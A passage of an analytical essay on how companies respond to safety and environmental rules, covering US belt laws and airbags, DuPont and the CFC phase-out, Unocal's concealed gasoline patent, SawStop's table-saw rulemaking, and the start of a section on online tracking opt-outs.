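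Insurers and safety groups expected belt laws to save lives, so they could hardly fight them. Instead they lobbied for laws that failed at least one of Dole's criteria. Illinois prohibited any reduction in damages for unbelted victims. California's law included a clause that would revoke it if the federal government counted it towards the two-thirds. Elsewhere legislators wanted weak laws for their own reasons. New Jersey capped its fine at $20, and most states let police penalise unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else. James Burnley, Dole's deputy, later said they were dismayed by the safety groups' tactic, because the criteria existed to make the laws enforceable.

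By September 1986 belt laws covered about half the population, but an appeals court noted that the laws apparently didn't meet the criteria. The condition was still unmet at the April 1989 deadline, and the requirement applied to all 1990 models.

By then most carmakers had stopped resisting. Dole's rule had given extra credit during the phase-in for cars that protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt, which in practice meant an airbag. In 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to let cars with only a driver's airbag keep qualifying after the phase-in, and the agency agreed to allow this until 1993. In 1988 Iacocca announced that Chrysler would make driver's airbags standard equipment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had supported Ford's request, forecast that carmakers would build 3.3 million cars with driver's airbags in the 1990 model year, about seven times as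 many as the year before.

### Lives saved by belts and by airbags

The belt laws increased belt use. The Transportation Research Board reports that national use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, and that use in states with new laws rose by more than 30 percentage points on average, although it often fell back somewhat within a year. Roos reports that use in New York reached 70%.

Albaum reprints the government's 1984 estimates of how many lives airbags and the other measures would each save per year, beyond those already saved with 12.5% of people wearing belts.

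| Measure | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags in all cars | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| Automatic belts, 20% use | 520 | 750 | 980 |
| Automatic belts, 70% use | 5,030 | 6,270 | 7,510 |
| Belt laws in all states, 40% use | 2,830 | 3,220 | 3,590 |
| Belt laws in all states, 70% use | 5,920 | 6,720 | 7,510 |

At the rate of belt use the country reached in 1987, belt laws provided about half the benefit of airbags. At New York's rate they provided slightly more, and they took effect at once, while airbags spread only as people replaced their cars. Airbags also give belted drivers some added protection, so adopting one measure was no reason to reject the other. The department rejected a proposal to require both, partly because that would have removed the carmakers' incentive to campaign for belt laws, but the country ended up with both.

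Airbags saved fewer people than these estimates suggested. Automotive Fleet (2004) reports a government estimate that they saved 15,000 lives in the twenty years after Dole's order. One likely reason is that belt use had risen to 79%, which left fewer unbelted people for airbags to save.

Early airbags also killed people, because they inflated hard enough to be fatal to a child or small adult sitting too close. NHTSA later counted about 290 deaths caused by frontal airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before 1998. Carmakers had warned of this danger early. In 1972 researchers sponsored by General Motors reported that an inflating airbag could seriously injure or kill a baboon placed out of the normal seating position, and in 1986 Ford gave the risk to children as a reason for starting with the driver's side. The department conceded in 1984 that it could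 not rule out the death of a child. The companies had an interest in delay, but they were right about this danger. Even so, the deaths were a small fraction of the number of lives airbags saved.

### What the delay cost

A rule that covers only new cars takes about ten years to reach its full effect. Starting it a year late delays every stage of that build-up, so the total loss equals the number of lives the rule would save in one year with every car equipped. If the 1971 estimate of 5,500 lives saved a year is right, the two-year postponement that followed Nixon's intervention would have led to about 11,000 additional deaths, minus the lives the interlock saved.

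That figure is almost certainly too high. The rule would probably have missed its original date anyway. In December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the passive restraint requirement but found that NHTSA had specified its crash-test dummy too loosely for tests to be repeatable. NHTSA settled on a better dummy only in August 1973, the month the original rule was to take effect.

The number of deaths caused by the 1981 repeal depends on which device carmakers would otherwise have installed. Using the midpoints of the 1984 estimates, each year of delay led to 6,190 deaths if the alternative was airbags, but only 750 if it was automatic belts that 20% of people wore. The companies' plans at the time suggested that the lower figure was closer.

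In 1984 the economist William Nordhaus, whose work the insurers supported, calculated that waiting for the states to pass belt laws, or for a trial programme that Ford had proposed, would cost $5 billion to $14 billion. Dole's final rule avoided much of that cost by requiring carmakers to start fitting automatic protection in September 1986, while they were still campaigning for belt laws. They therefore could not plan their 1987 models on the assumption that the campaign would succeed.

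## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Most carmakers resisted the airbag rule until they could no longer avoid it. The American chemical company DuPont also at first fought controls on its product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but in 1986 it publicly supported controls.

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. DuPont sold them under the name Freon, mainly for use in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and for cleaning electronic parts. They were cheap and non-toxic. By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy written with the help of DuPont officials.

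CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can start again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, chlorine reacts with cloud particles in the very cold air, which makes the loss much worse, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it harms people and wildlife.

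### From opposition to a phase-out

In June 1975 DuPont ran a newspaper advertisement promising to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard through ozone loss. Greenpeace's campaign paper *Du Pont* compares that promise with a 1979 company statement that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion. The statement was true at the time, because the case against CFCs still rested on chemistry and models. DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A company spokesman warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

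Consumers acted against CFCs before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other big brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out nonessential aerosol uses. European governments refused to do the same, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They also had too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

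When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend controls to refrigeration and other uses, DuPont helped set up a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

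In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. In September 1986, just after the Alliance announced the same change of position, DuPont publicly backed international limits.

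A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported the treaty but maintained that the science justified a ceiling, not an immediate cut. It wanted 20 to 30 years to move to substitutes, while the EPA wanted the change made in ten. In March 1988 an international panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen, by up to 6% in winter. That month DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments meeting in London replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

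### Why DuPont changed sides

The commercial explanation starts with prices. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, which were barely profitable. It hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. Selling 40% of the old volume at five to ten times the old price would bring in two to four times the revenue. HCFCs cost more to make, so the revenue figures overstate the gain, but DuPont expected wider margins because few companies had the skill to produce them.

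Customers would not have paid these prices while CFCs were still available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. They could afford the change, though. If refrigerant is 1% of the cost of a refrigerator, a tenfold rise in its price adds 9% to the total.

Puller reports that some analysts go further and think DuPont moved ahead of schedule in the hope of speeding up regulation and hurting rivals who had no substitutes. European producers suspected the same in 1986, when they feared DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. DuPont had made no breakthrough, and had stopped its own research a few years earlier. ICI in Britain and the other large producers could also develop substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe them as joint winners, each planning to specialise in different compounds to limit competition. The losers were small producers, especially in developing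 countries. In London those countries asked for access to the new technology, but the treaty's members rejected compulsory licensing. The rule therefore raised costs mostly for rivals too small to have worried DuPont.

Profit also doesn't explain the timing. Substitutes would have sold at high prices in 1980 too, but DuPont fought that rule. By 1986, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and strict limits in the United States alone had become a real prospect. NRDC, an environmental group with a stake in the story, describes in *Clean Air Warrior* how it had sued the EPA for failing to act and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production. A US-only limit would have repeated the aerosol episode on a larger scale. Steed and the Alliance's director both believed that such a limit was coming unless industry acted first. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on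 assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise over a faster national phase-out. This was forestalling, though unusually the milder measure was itself binding.

The science explanation is strongest for the 1988 decision. The scientific evidence changed between September 1987 and March 1988, while DuPont's markets and its stake in substitutes stayed much the same. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical. They point out that DuPont's managers knew the panel's findings would speed up regulation, and that one vice-president argued for announcing first because another producer would otherwise take the credit. They also disagree with a Harvard Business School case study that treats 1988 as the turning point. They argue that the company had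 committed itself in 1986 and that the 1988 decision only brought the end date forward. They seem right about the direction of policy, but in 1987 DuPont was still asking for decades to complete the phase-out, and it took new measurements to change that.

Neither expiring patents nor new leadership explains DuPont's decision to give up CFCs. Popular accounts sometimes claim that its patents were running out, but Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates their expiry to the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. Smith also finds that the same kind of management ran the company throughout. Liability is harder to judge. DuPont had promised in print to stop making CFCs once the evidence was in, so it would have been harder to defend in court after 1988, but Maxwell and Briscoe record no official who cited lawsuits as a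 reason.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that the threat of US-only rules best explains why DuPont wanted a treaty, while the profits it expected explain why it could accept one.

### What DuPont did not get

The new market disappointed the company. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable CFC that DuPont still sold, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for its replacement. Aerosol and foam makers also left faster than DuPont had planned.

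In 1990 Congress taxed some of the extra profit that CFC producers could make by raising prices as the legal supply shrank. It also limited HCFCs, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had urged lawmakers to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready, and had warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Some cooling equipment did need HCFCs for a time, but DuPont also needed to recover the cost of its factories. By 1991 it had accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs and was pressing the EPA to end CFC production sooner. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

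### The ozone layer since

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Since peaking around 2000, the concentration of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the UN's 2022 assessment, which projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The UN's scientists have released the executive summary of their 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

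The ozone hole can still be large in individual years. The 2026 Antarctic hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold. Paul Newman, who formerly led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

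A more lasting problem is that the treaty still lets factories use CFCs and similar compounds as raw materials for other chemicals, and some of this material leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

### The replacements and the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and HCFCs. They contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete ozone, but many of them trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing 10% to 15% a year, and the Montreal Protocol's success was one of the main reasons. That October the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up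 to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Of the protocol's 198 members, 175 have ratified the amendment.

The commercial pattern recurred in the United States. DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015. Chemours invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs, a newer family of refrigerants that cause much less warming than most HFCs. The Intercept (2018) used EPA records to show that Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to promote HFOs. According to the article, Chemours also wanted help holding off alternatives that were even better for the environment.

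Makers of replacement refrigerants and equipment, along with environmental groups, backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which cuts HFC production and consumption 85% by 2036. Supporters included the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the successor to the group that DuPont helped found in 1980 to resist CFC rules. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* lists Chemours among the companies that sued over the EPA's 2023 rule under the law on which refrigerants new equipment may use.

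In May 2026 the EPA loosened that rule, which limits a gas's global warming potential, the heat it traps compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. New supermarket systems had to get below 150 or 300, depending on size, from 2027. They now have until January 2032, with an interim limit of 1,400, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The EPA estimated that the change would save $976 million by 2050. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) points out that this estimate fully counted only the savings from buying cheaper, older equipment and left out losses to manufacturers who had prepared for the original dates. One of them, Hillphoenix, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory.

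Trade groups sued in June to restore the old deadlines, and one called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). California sued in July. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA should have relaxed the rule further. The overall caps on HFC supply remain in force, and the EPA issued companies' 2027 allowances in October.

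### Why profit and protection coincided

The Montreal Protocol limited how much of each chemical countries could produce and let companies compete to supply substitutes. DuPont could profit only by selling something that did less damage, whereas a cigarette company could advertise "less tar" without removing any. Companies would not build plants to make substitutes until they believed the limit would hold. Moving a deadline late penalises companies that invested on time and rewards those that waited, as the American HFC dispute shows.

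Government scientists could also measure the result without relying on the producers. They tracked CFCs and ozone in the open air, as they still do, and so could catch errors in what companies or countries reported. The air now contains more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed this discrepancy, encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily, and asked the treaty's scientific panel for further analysis.

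Competition among substitutes for CFCs protected customers from DuPont. If HCFCs had been the only alternative, the company's warnings against restricting them would have been much harder to dismiss. Water-based cleaning and CFC-free aerosols gave Congress evidence that at least some users could manage without HCFCs.

HFCs were a complete success by the Montreal Protocol's original measure, damage to ozone, but they also contribute to climate change. Maxwell and Briscoe described this problem in 1997, nineteen years before the Kigali agreement brought HFCs under the treaty.

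## Patented remedies: California gasoline and table saws

DuPont had to compete with other suppliers of CFC substitutes. A company that holds patents on the remedy has a stronger position, because competitors may have to pay it to comply with the law. The oil company Unocal did not disclose a patent application while California wrote a gasoline standard that drew on its research. SawStop, a maker of table saws, was open about its patents, but they became the main argument against the rule it wanted.

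### Unocal's research and the 1991 standard

In 1988 California's legislature ordered the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), to cut pollution from cars by cost-effective means, which could include changing the composition of gasoline. CARB then issued two sets of gasoline rules. For the second, stricter set, it ran no studies of its own and relied on research from the industry.

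The FTC's March 2003 complaint, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, gives the most detailed account of Unocal's role. It presents the agency's side of the case, though it quotes Unocal's letters.

In 1990 Unocal's scientists studied how eight properties of gasoline affected three kinds of exhaust pollution. One property was T50, the temperature at which half of the fuel has evaporated. On 13 December the company applied for a patent on low-emission gasoline based on the results.

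CARB's draft limits, which it discussed at a public workshop on 11 June 1991, did not include T50. Nine days later Unocal presented its results to CARB's staff and argued that T50 mattered. It also recommended a "predictive model", a formula that estimates a fuel's emissions from its properties, so that refiners could choose among recipes. According to the FTC, Unocal's managers had already decided not to mention the patent application. On 1 July Unocal gave CARB its equations in confidence, writing that they "may represent a competitive advantage", and said it would consider publishing them if CARB pursued the predictive model. CARB agreed to develop one. On 27 August Unocal wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to other oil companies and the public.

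CARB used the equations to set a limit on T50. The standard it adopted on 22 November 1991 restricted eight properties of gasoline, and Unocal's pending patent claims covered five of them. In March 1992 Unocal amended its claims to match the standard more closely. It also opposed giving small refiners two extra years to comply, arguing that the delay would make the standard less cost-effective, and again did not mention royalties. The patent office granted the patent in February 1994. Unocal announced it on 31 January 1995, after refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants.

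### A royalty on every gallon

Six large refiners sued to invalidate Unocal's patent and lost. A jury found that they had infringed it and set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon on infringing gasoline from March to July 1996. They paid Unocal $91 million, including costs and lawyers' fees, and a court later applied the same rate to all infringing gasoline in California. Refiners that had not gone to court could get a licence for 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon.

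Californians used about 14.8 billion gallons of gasoline a year, and the summer standard applied for up to eight months. If Unocal had collected the jury's royalty of 5.75 cents on every summer gallon, the total would have been about $570 million a year (14.8 billion × 8/12 × $0.0575). Unocal's own economist testified that 90% of any royalty would be passed on to drivers, which is about 5 cents a gallon at the jury's rate. Unocal said publicly that it expected less, up to $150 million a year from licences.

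Puller treats the episode as a case of raising rivals' costs. That explanation fits 1991, when Unocal still refined gasoline in California. After it sold its refineries there in 1997, the royalties were only a source of income.

The FTC objected to the gasoline's price, not its effect on the air. It argued that if CARB had known about Unocal's patent application, CARB could have counted royalties as a cost or chosen limits that avoided Unocal's claims. Refiners could have negotiated before they rebuilt their plants, while they could still threaten to design around the patent. One industry cost study that CARB used already included royalties on other companies' patents, so it could have included Unocal's.

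### The right to petition

Unocal's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which companies do not break antitrust law merely by trying to influence the passage or enforcement of laws. In November 2003 an FTC administrative law judge dismissed the complaint. According to the FTC's case summary, he ruled that the doctrine covered much of Unocal's conduct and that the case raised patent questions outside the agency's jurisdiction.

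Puller's account ends with that dismissal, but in July 2004 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to reinstate the complaint. Chairman Timothy Muris wrote that Unocal's argument would let a business "lie to a government rulemaker" and then "swing the trap shut" once the rule was in place. The commissioners accepted that false statements lose their protection only in limited circumstances, such as when a company makes them deliberately, outside the political arena, on a verifiable point that decides the outcome. If the allegations were true, CARB's proceeding qualified, because the law limited CARB's discretion and CARB had to rely on facts from companies. A company that made the same omission while lobbying legislators would probably have been protected.

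Read literally, Unocal's August letter released only data, while the patent covered gasoline. But CARB had just received a letter calling the equations a possible competitive advantage, so it would naturally have read the August letter as giving up that advantage. In March 1995 Unocal also assured California's governor that it would not stop refiners from supplying the new gasoline. It met CARB's staff that month and filed another patent application five days later. It eventually held five related patents.

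The trial ended in January 2005, but Unocal settled before the judge ruled, while Chevron was buying the company for $18 billion. The FTC announced in June that the two companies would stop enforcing the patents, drop their lawsuits and release the remaining patent rights to the public. Unocal admitted no violation, and no judge decided whether it had deceived CARB.

### How SawStop's saw works

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it. SawStop's saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. The human body conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. The saw then drives a brake into the blade, which stops within milliseconds, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The owner has to replace the blade and the brake cartridge, which costs about $95. Aluminium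 and very wet wood can also set off the brake, so the saw has a bypass mode that disables it until the next restart.

Stephen Gass, the inventor, and his colleagues formed SawStop in 2000. In April 2003, more than a year before they sold their first saw, they petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household products, to require protection of this kind on table saws. The agency opened a rulemaking in 2011. UL, an organisation that writes voluntary product standards, put similar requirements to a vote in 2015 and 2016, and both votes failed. The CPSC proposed a rule in 2017.

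The CPSC's revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), kept the 2017 limit. When a probe standing in for a finger moves into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second, the cut may be no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. UL had identified 4 millimetres as the depth at which a finger wound becomes complex to treat, and the CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe lacks an outer layer of skin. At that speed, the saw has about 3.5 milliseconds to react. In the agency's tests, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe. A Bosch saw, which used a small explosive charge to pull the blade down, cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into it.

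### Fingers saved and prices raised

The CPSC estimated that 49,176 people needed medical treatment in 2017 after touching a table saw blade, and that about 9% of them lost all or part of a finger. It estimated that these injuries cost $3.97 billion, 69% of which was for pain and suffering, which it valued using jury awards. It then used this total to calculate the rule's net benefit under low and high estimates of compliance costs.

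| | Low cost estimate | High cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added manufacturing cost, small portable saw | $193 | $651 |
| Fall in annual table saw sales | 17% | about 50% |
| Net benefit per year, as published | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Net benefit per year, at 90% effectiveness | $2.07 billion | $1.11 billion |

For portable saws, which make up most of the market, the low cost estimate comes from SawStop and the high one from the Power Tool Institute, its competitors' trade group. The rule passed the test even on the opponents' estimate of manufacturing cost. The last row corrects an inconsistency in the CPSC's analysis, which assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of injury costs but counted all of them when calculating the published range.

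It is harder to estimate how many injuries would happen without the rule. Since 2010 a voluntary standard has required new saws to have an improved blade guard, which users can remove. In a study of 2017 injuries, the CPSC found the risk about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. Yet emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, even as the new guards became more common. The agency relied on this trend rather than the study, and suggested that cautious people might have been more likely to own the newer saws. If the guards do work, the case for the rule is much weaker. The CPSC said only that net benefits would then "not be strongly negative and could be positive".

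Opponents also objected on principle. Unlike exhaust fumes, which harm everyone, a table saw mostly injures its user, who could already buy a SawStop. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation, and some critics owned SawStop saws. The CPSC replied that careful users also get hurt, for example when the blade throws the wood back and pulls a hand in. They do, but they can take that risk into account when choosing a saw. The proposal would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest models, to $400 or more.

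The evidence that the saw works is better than the evidence for cigarette filters. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. Those are the company's own figures, but the CPSC could test the saws itself.

### More than 100 patents

SawStop already fitted its technology to every saw it made, so the rule would have cost it almost nothing. Its competitors would have had to redesign their saws and either invent another system or buy a licence. This closely matches Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that shuts out competitors at little cost to the dominant firm, except that SawStop was not dominant. It specialised in expensive saws, and its cheapest cost $900.

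The CPSC voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish the revised proposal. The dissenter, Peter Feldman, objected in a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) that the petitioner held more than 100 related patents and that the agency did not know which of them mattered or what a licence would cost. In *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, Feldman (2023) pressed SawStop and its owner since 2017, the German toolmaker TTS, for answers. He quoted a 2019 email in which the head of TTS's North American business declined to work out licence terms until it appeared "that it would not be a futile exercise". He also pointed to Bosch, whose saw the US International Trade Commission had barred from import in January 2017 because it infringed two SawStop patents. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*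 (Stuart, 2024) reported that other manufacturers told the CPSC that SawStop had refused to license its technology.

The CPSC left royalties out of its cost estimate because they transfer money between groups without using up resources. That is standard in cost-benefit analysis, but buyers would still have had to pay the royalties.

The agency answered the monopoly objection by saying that its rule required a result and left the method open. It cited the Austrian manufacturer Felder, which had developed a saw that senses a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down. It also proposed giving companies 36 months to comply. Richard Trumka, a commissioner who voted for the proposal, thought the patents might not be the real obstacle. Bosch and three other large companies had run a joint venture that appeared to have produced a workable system of its own. He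 suspected that they were afraid to sell it because a safer model would invite lawsuits over injuries on their other saws.

Trumka wanted a much earlier deadline and said that waiting three years would mean 150,000 more injuries. An earlier deadline would have prevented more injuries, but it would also have strengthened SawStop's bargaining position by giving competitors less time to design around its patents.

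### One patent offered, three enforced

On 28 February 2024, the day of a CPSC hearing, SawStop (2024) promised to dedicate one patent to the public on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called this patent their key obstacle. *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (Yaniz, 2024) quotes him as saying the company would not let it be "an obstacle to a safer future". Opponents warned in Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* that if the government effectively required SawStop's technology, the company "could demand any license terms it wants".

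The offer also had a practical weakness. Competitors would have needed compliant saws ready to manufacture by the time the rule took effect, but until then the patent would still have stopped them from making any without a licence.

At the hearing Howard said "We are not a gatekeeper" and, when commissioners asked him to commit to licensing the company's other patents, called the topic moot. Eleven weeks later SawStop sued Felder for infringing three of those patents, which covered retracting the blade, detecting motion and moving the safety mechanism (SawStop, 2024). The CPSC had cited Felder's system as evidence of competition. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) concluded that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper". SawStop had never promised to stop enforcing those patents, and it alleged that Felder had known about two of them since 2020. But the suit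 badly damaged the argument that competitors could easily find another method. The companies settled that July, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*, so no court decided whether Felder's system infringed.

Carrier Management (2025) reports that lawmakers of both parties opposed the rule in 2024 because a single manufacturer owned the technology. In August 2025 the CPSC, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it planned to drop the proposal. In September the FTC recommended scrapping it along with more than 170 other regulations that the FTC considered harmful to competition. The FTC had once prosecuted Unocal for concealing a patent, but here it objected to a rule because of patents that were publicly known. The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave no reason except that the agency no longer intended to issue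 a final rule.

The National Consumers League, which had supported the rule, called the FTC's recommendation outrageous. Adams's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* quotes the league's chief executive as calling the rule technology-neutral. The rule's text was neutral, but the CPSC had not established that the patents would allow it to be neutral in practice.

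### What happens when competitors can copy

Opening SawStop's patents to everyone would have removed the monopoly objection, but inventors have less reason to work on a safeguard if competitors can copy it for free. Puller quantifies this trade-off in a model of two competing firms and a regulator that revises its standard. The first column of the table below shows the share of each firm's technology that the other firm gets for free. The third column, derived from his formula, adds what a firm develops to what it copies.

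| Share copied | Innovation by each firm | Technology each firm ends up with | Harm removed per unit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 97% | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.266 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 95% | 0.265 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 93% | 0.262 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.258 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.258 |

In this model, firms innovate to gain an edge over competitors, and copying removes that edge. Once competitors can copy 80% of a technology, no firm develops new technology, and the regulator settles for a weaker standard.

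The loss of welfare looks small. Welfare would be 0.178 without any rule, so a rule with no innovation still achieves over 90% of the available gain. But that result depends on Puller's assumption that firms can meet any standard at some price, with innovation only making it cheaper. In his numbers, innovation cuts the cost of compliance by only about 8%. No manufacturer could have met a 3.5-millimetre limit before someone invented a way to do so, so a weaker incentive to innovate would have reduced welfare far more in SawStop's case. Moderate copying does little damage in the table, since welfare is as high at 40% copying as at zero.

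In Puller's model, copying is free. A licence also spreads the technology but pays the inventor. Licensing could therefore resolve the dilemma, as long as the price is not high enough to recreate the monopoly.

### Disclosure, licences and performance standards

The simplest protection is for a regulator to require anyone who submits technical evidence to list the patents and pending applications that cover the proposal. Oil and car companies had already agreed to a stricter rule among themselves. Their 1989 research agreement, which Unocal signed, barred members from patenting the joint programme's work unless a patent was necessary to keep the results free for everyone. Members could keep their independent research private, but the FTC argued that Unocal's results became part of the joint work when it presented them to the group in September 1991. Disclosure would have helped CARB, which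 could still have chosen different limits that year, but would have done little for the CPSC, which knew that SawStop held many patents and could not find out the licensing terms.

Regulators therefore need licence terms before they make a rule, while they can still refuse. Feldman asked SawStop to commit to "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" licences, but "reasonable" could cover a wide range of royalties. Unocal's own licences cost 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon, and the jury awarded 5.75. A written maximum royalty would be clearer. SawStop's owner did not want to design licences until a rule looked likely, and the CPSC could not estimate royalties without knowing the terms. The CPSC also had no power to license patents or control prices. A regulator could break such a deadlock by making the patent owner act first, with a rule that lapses unless the owner signs a commitment by a fixed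 date, much as Dole made her airbag requirement depend on state belt laws.

A performance standard leaves room for other inventions because it names the result to achieve, whereas a design standard names the technology to use. The CPSC did not prescribe a test probe, because a probe suited to electrical sensing might fail a saw that used heat or a camera. But a performance standard protects competition only if companies can pass the test without the patent. California's predictive model, which CARB added in 1994, let refiners vary their recipes, but T50 was one of its inputs. The FTC alleged that refiners still could not avoid Unocal's patent claims at a reasonable cost. A neutral test also does little good if one company controls access to it, as can happen when only one company has the key to a watermark detector.

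The chief counsel for advocacy at the Small Business Administration suggested a narrower rule that would let manufacturers keep selling ordinary table saws as long as each manufacturer also offered a model with injury protection. The CPSC considered a version of this and objected that it would prevent fewer injuries and be harder to enforce. But it would have limited what SawStop could charge for a licence, because buyers who found the protected saws too expensive could still have bought ordinary ones.

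## Opting out of online tracking: AdChoices and Do Not Track

Around 2010, American advertisers faced pressure to adopt Do Not Track, a short message sent by a web browser. Anyone could legally copy it, unlike SawStop's saw, and a programmer could build it in minutes. But it protected people only if the companies that received the message chose to act on it.

The message concerned behavioural advertising, in which companies choose ads for people based on their earlier browsing. An ad network arranges for many unrelated websites to load its content. When somebody opens a page on one of these sites, the network stores a cookie, a small text file, in their browser. It can read the cookie again on every other site it works with, so it builds a record of the pages the browser has visited on those sites.

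### Opt-out cookies and the AdChoices icon

The big networks had let people opt out of tracking for more than a decade. People could visit the website of a network or trade group and get another cookie that recorded their choice. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who later worked at the FTC, explains the weaknesses of this method in *The History of the Do Not Track Header* (2011). People who cleared their cookies to avoid tracking also erased their opt-outs. And because a browser sends a cookie only to the domain that set it, no single cookie could cover every network. Soghoian wrote a browser add-on that installed the opt-out cookies automatically, eventually more than 100 of them.

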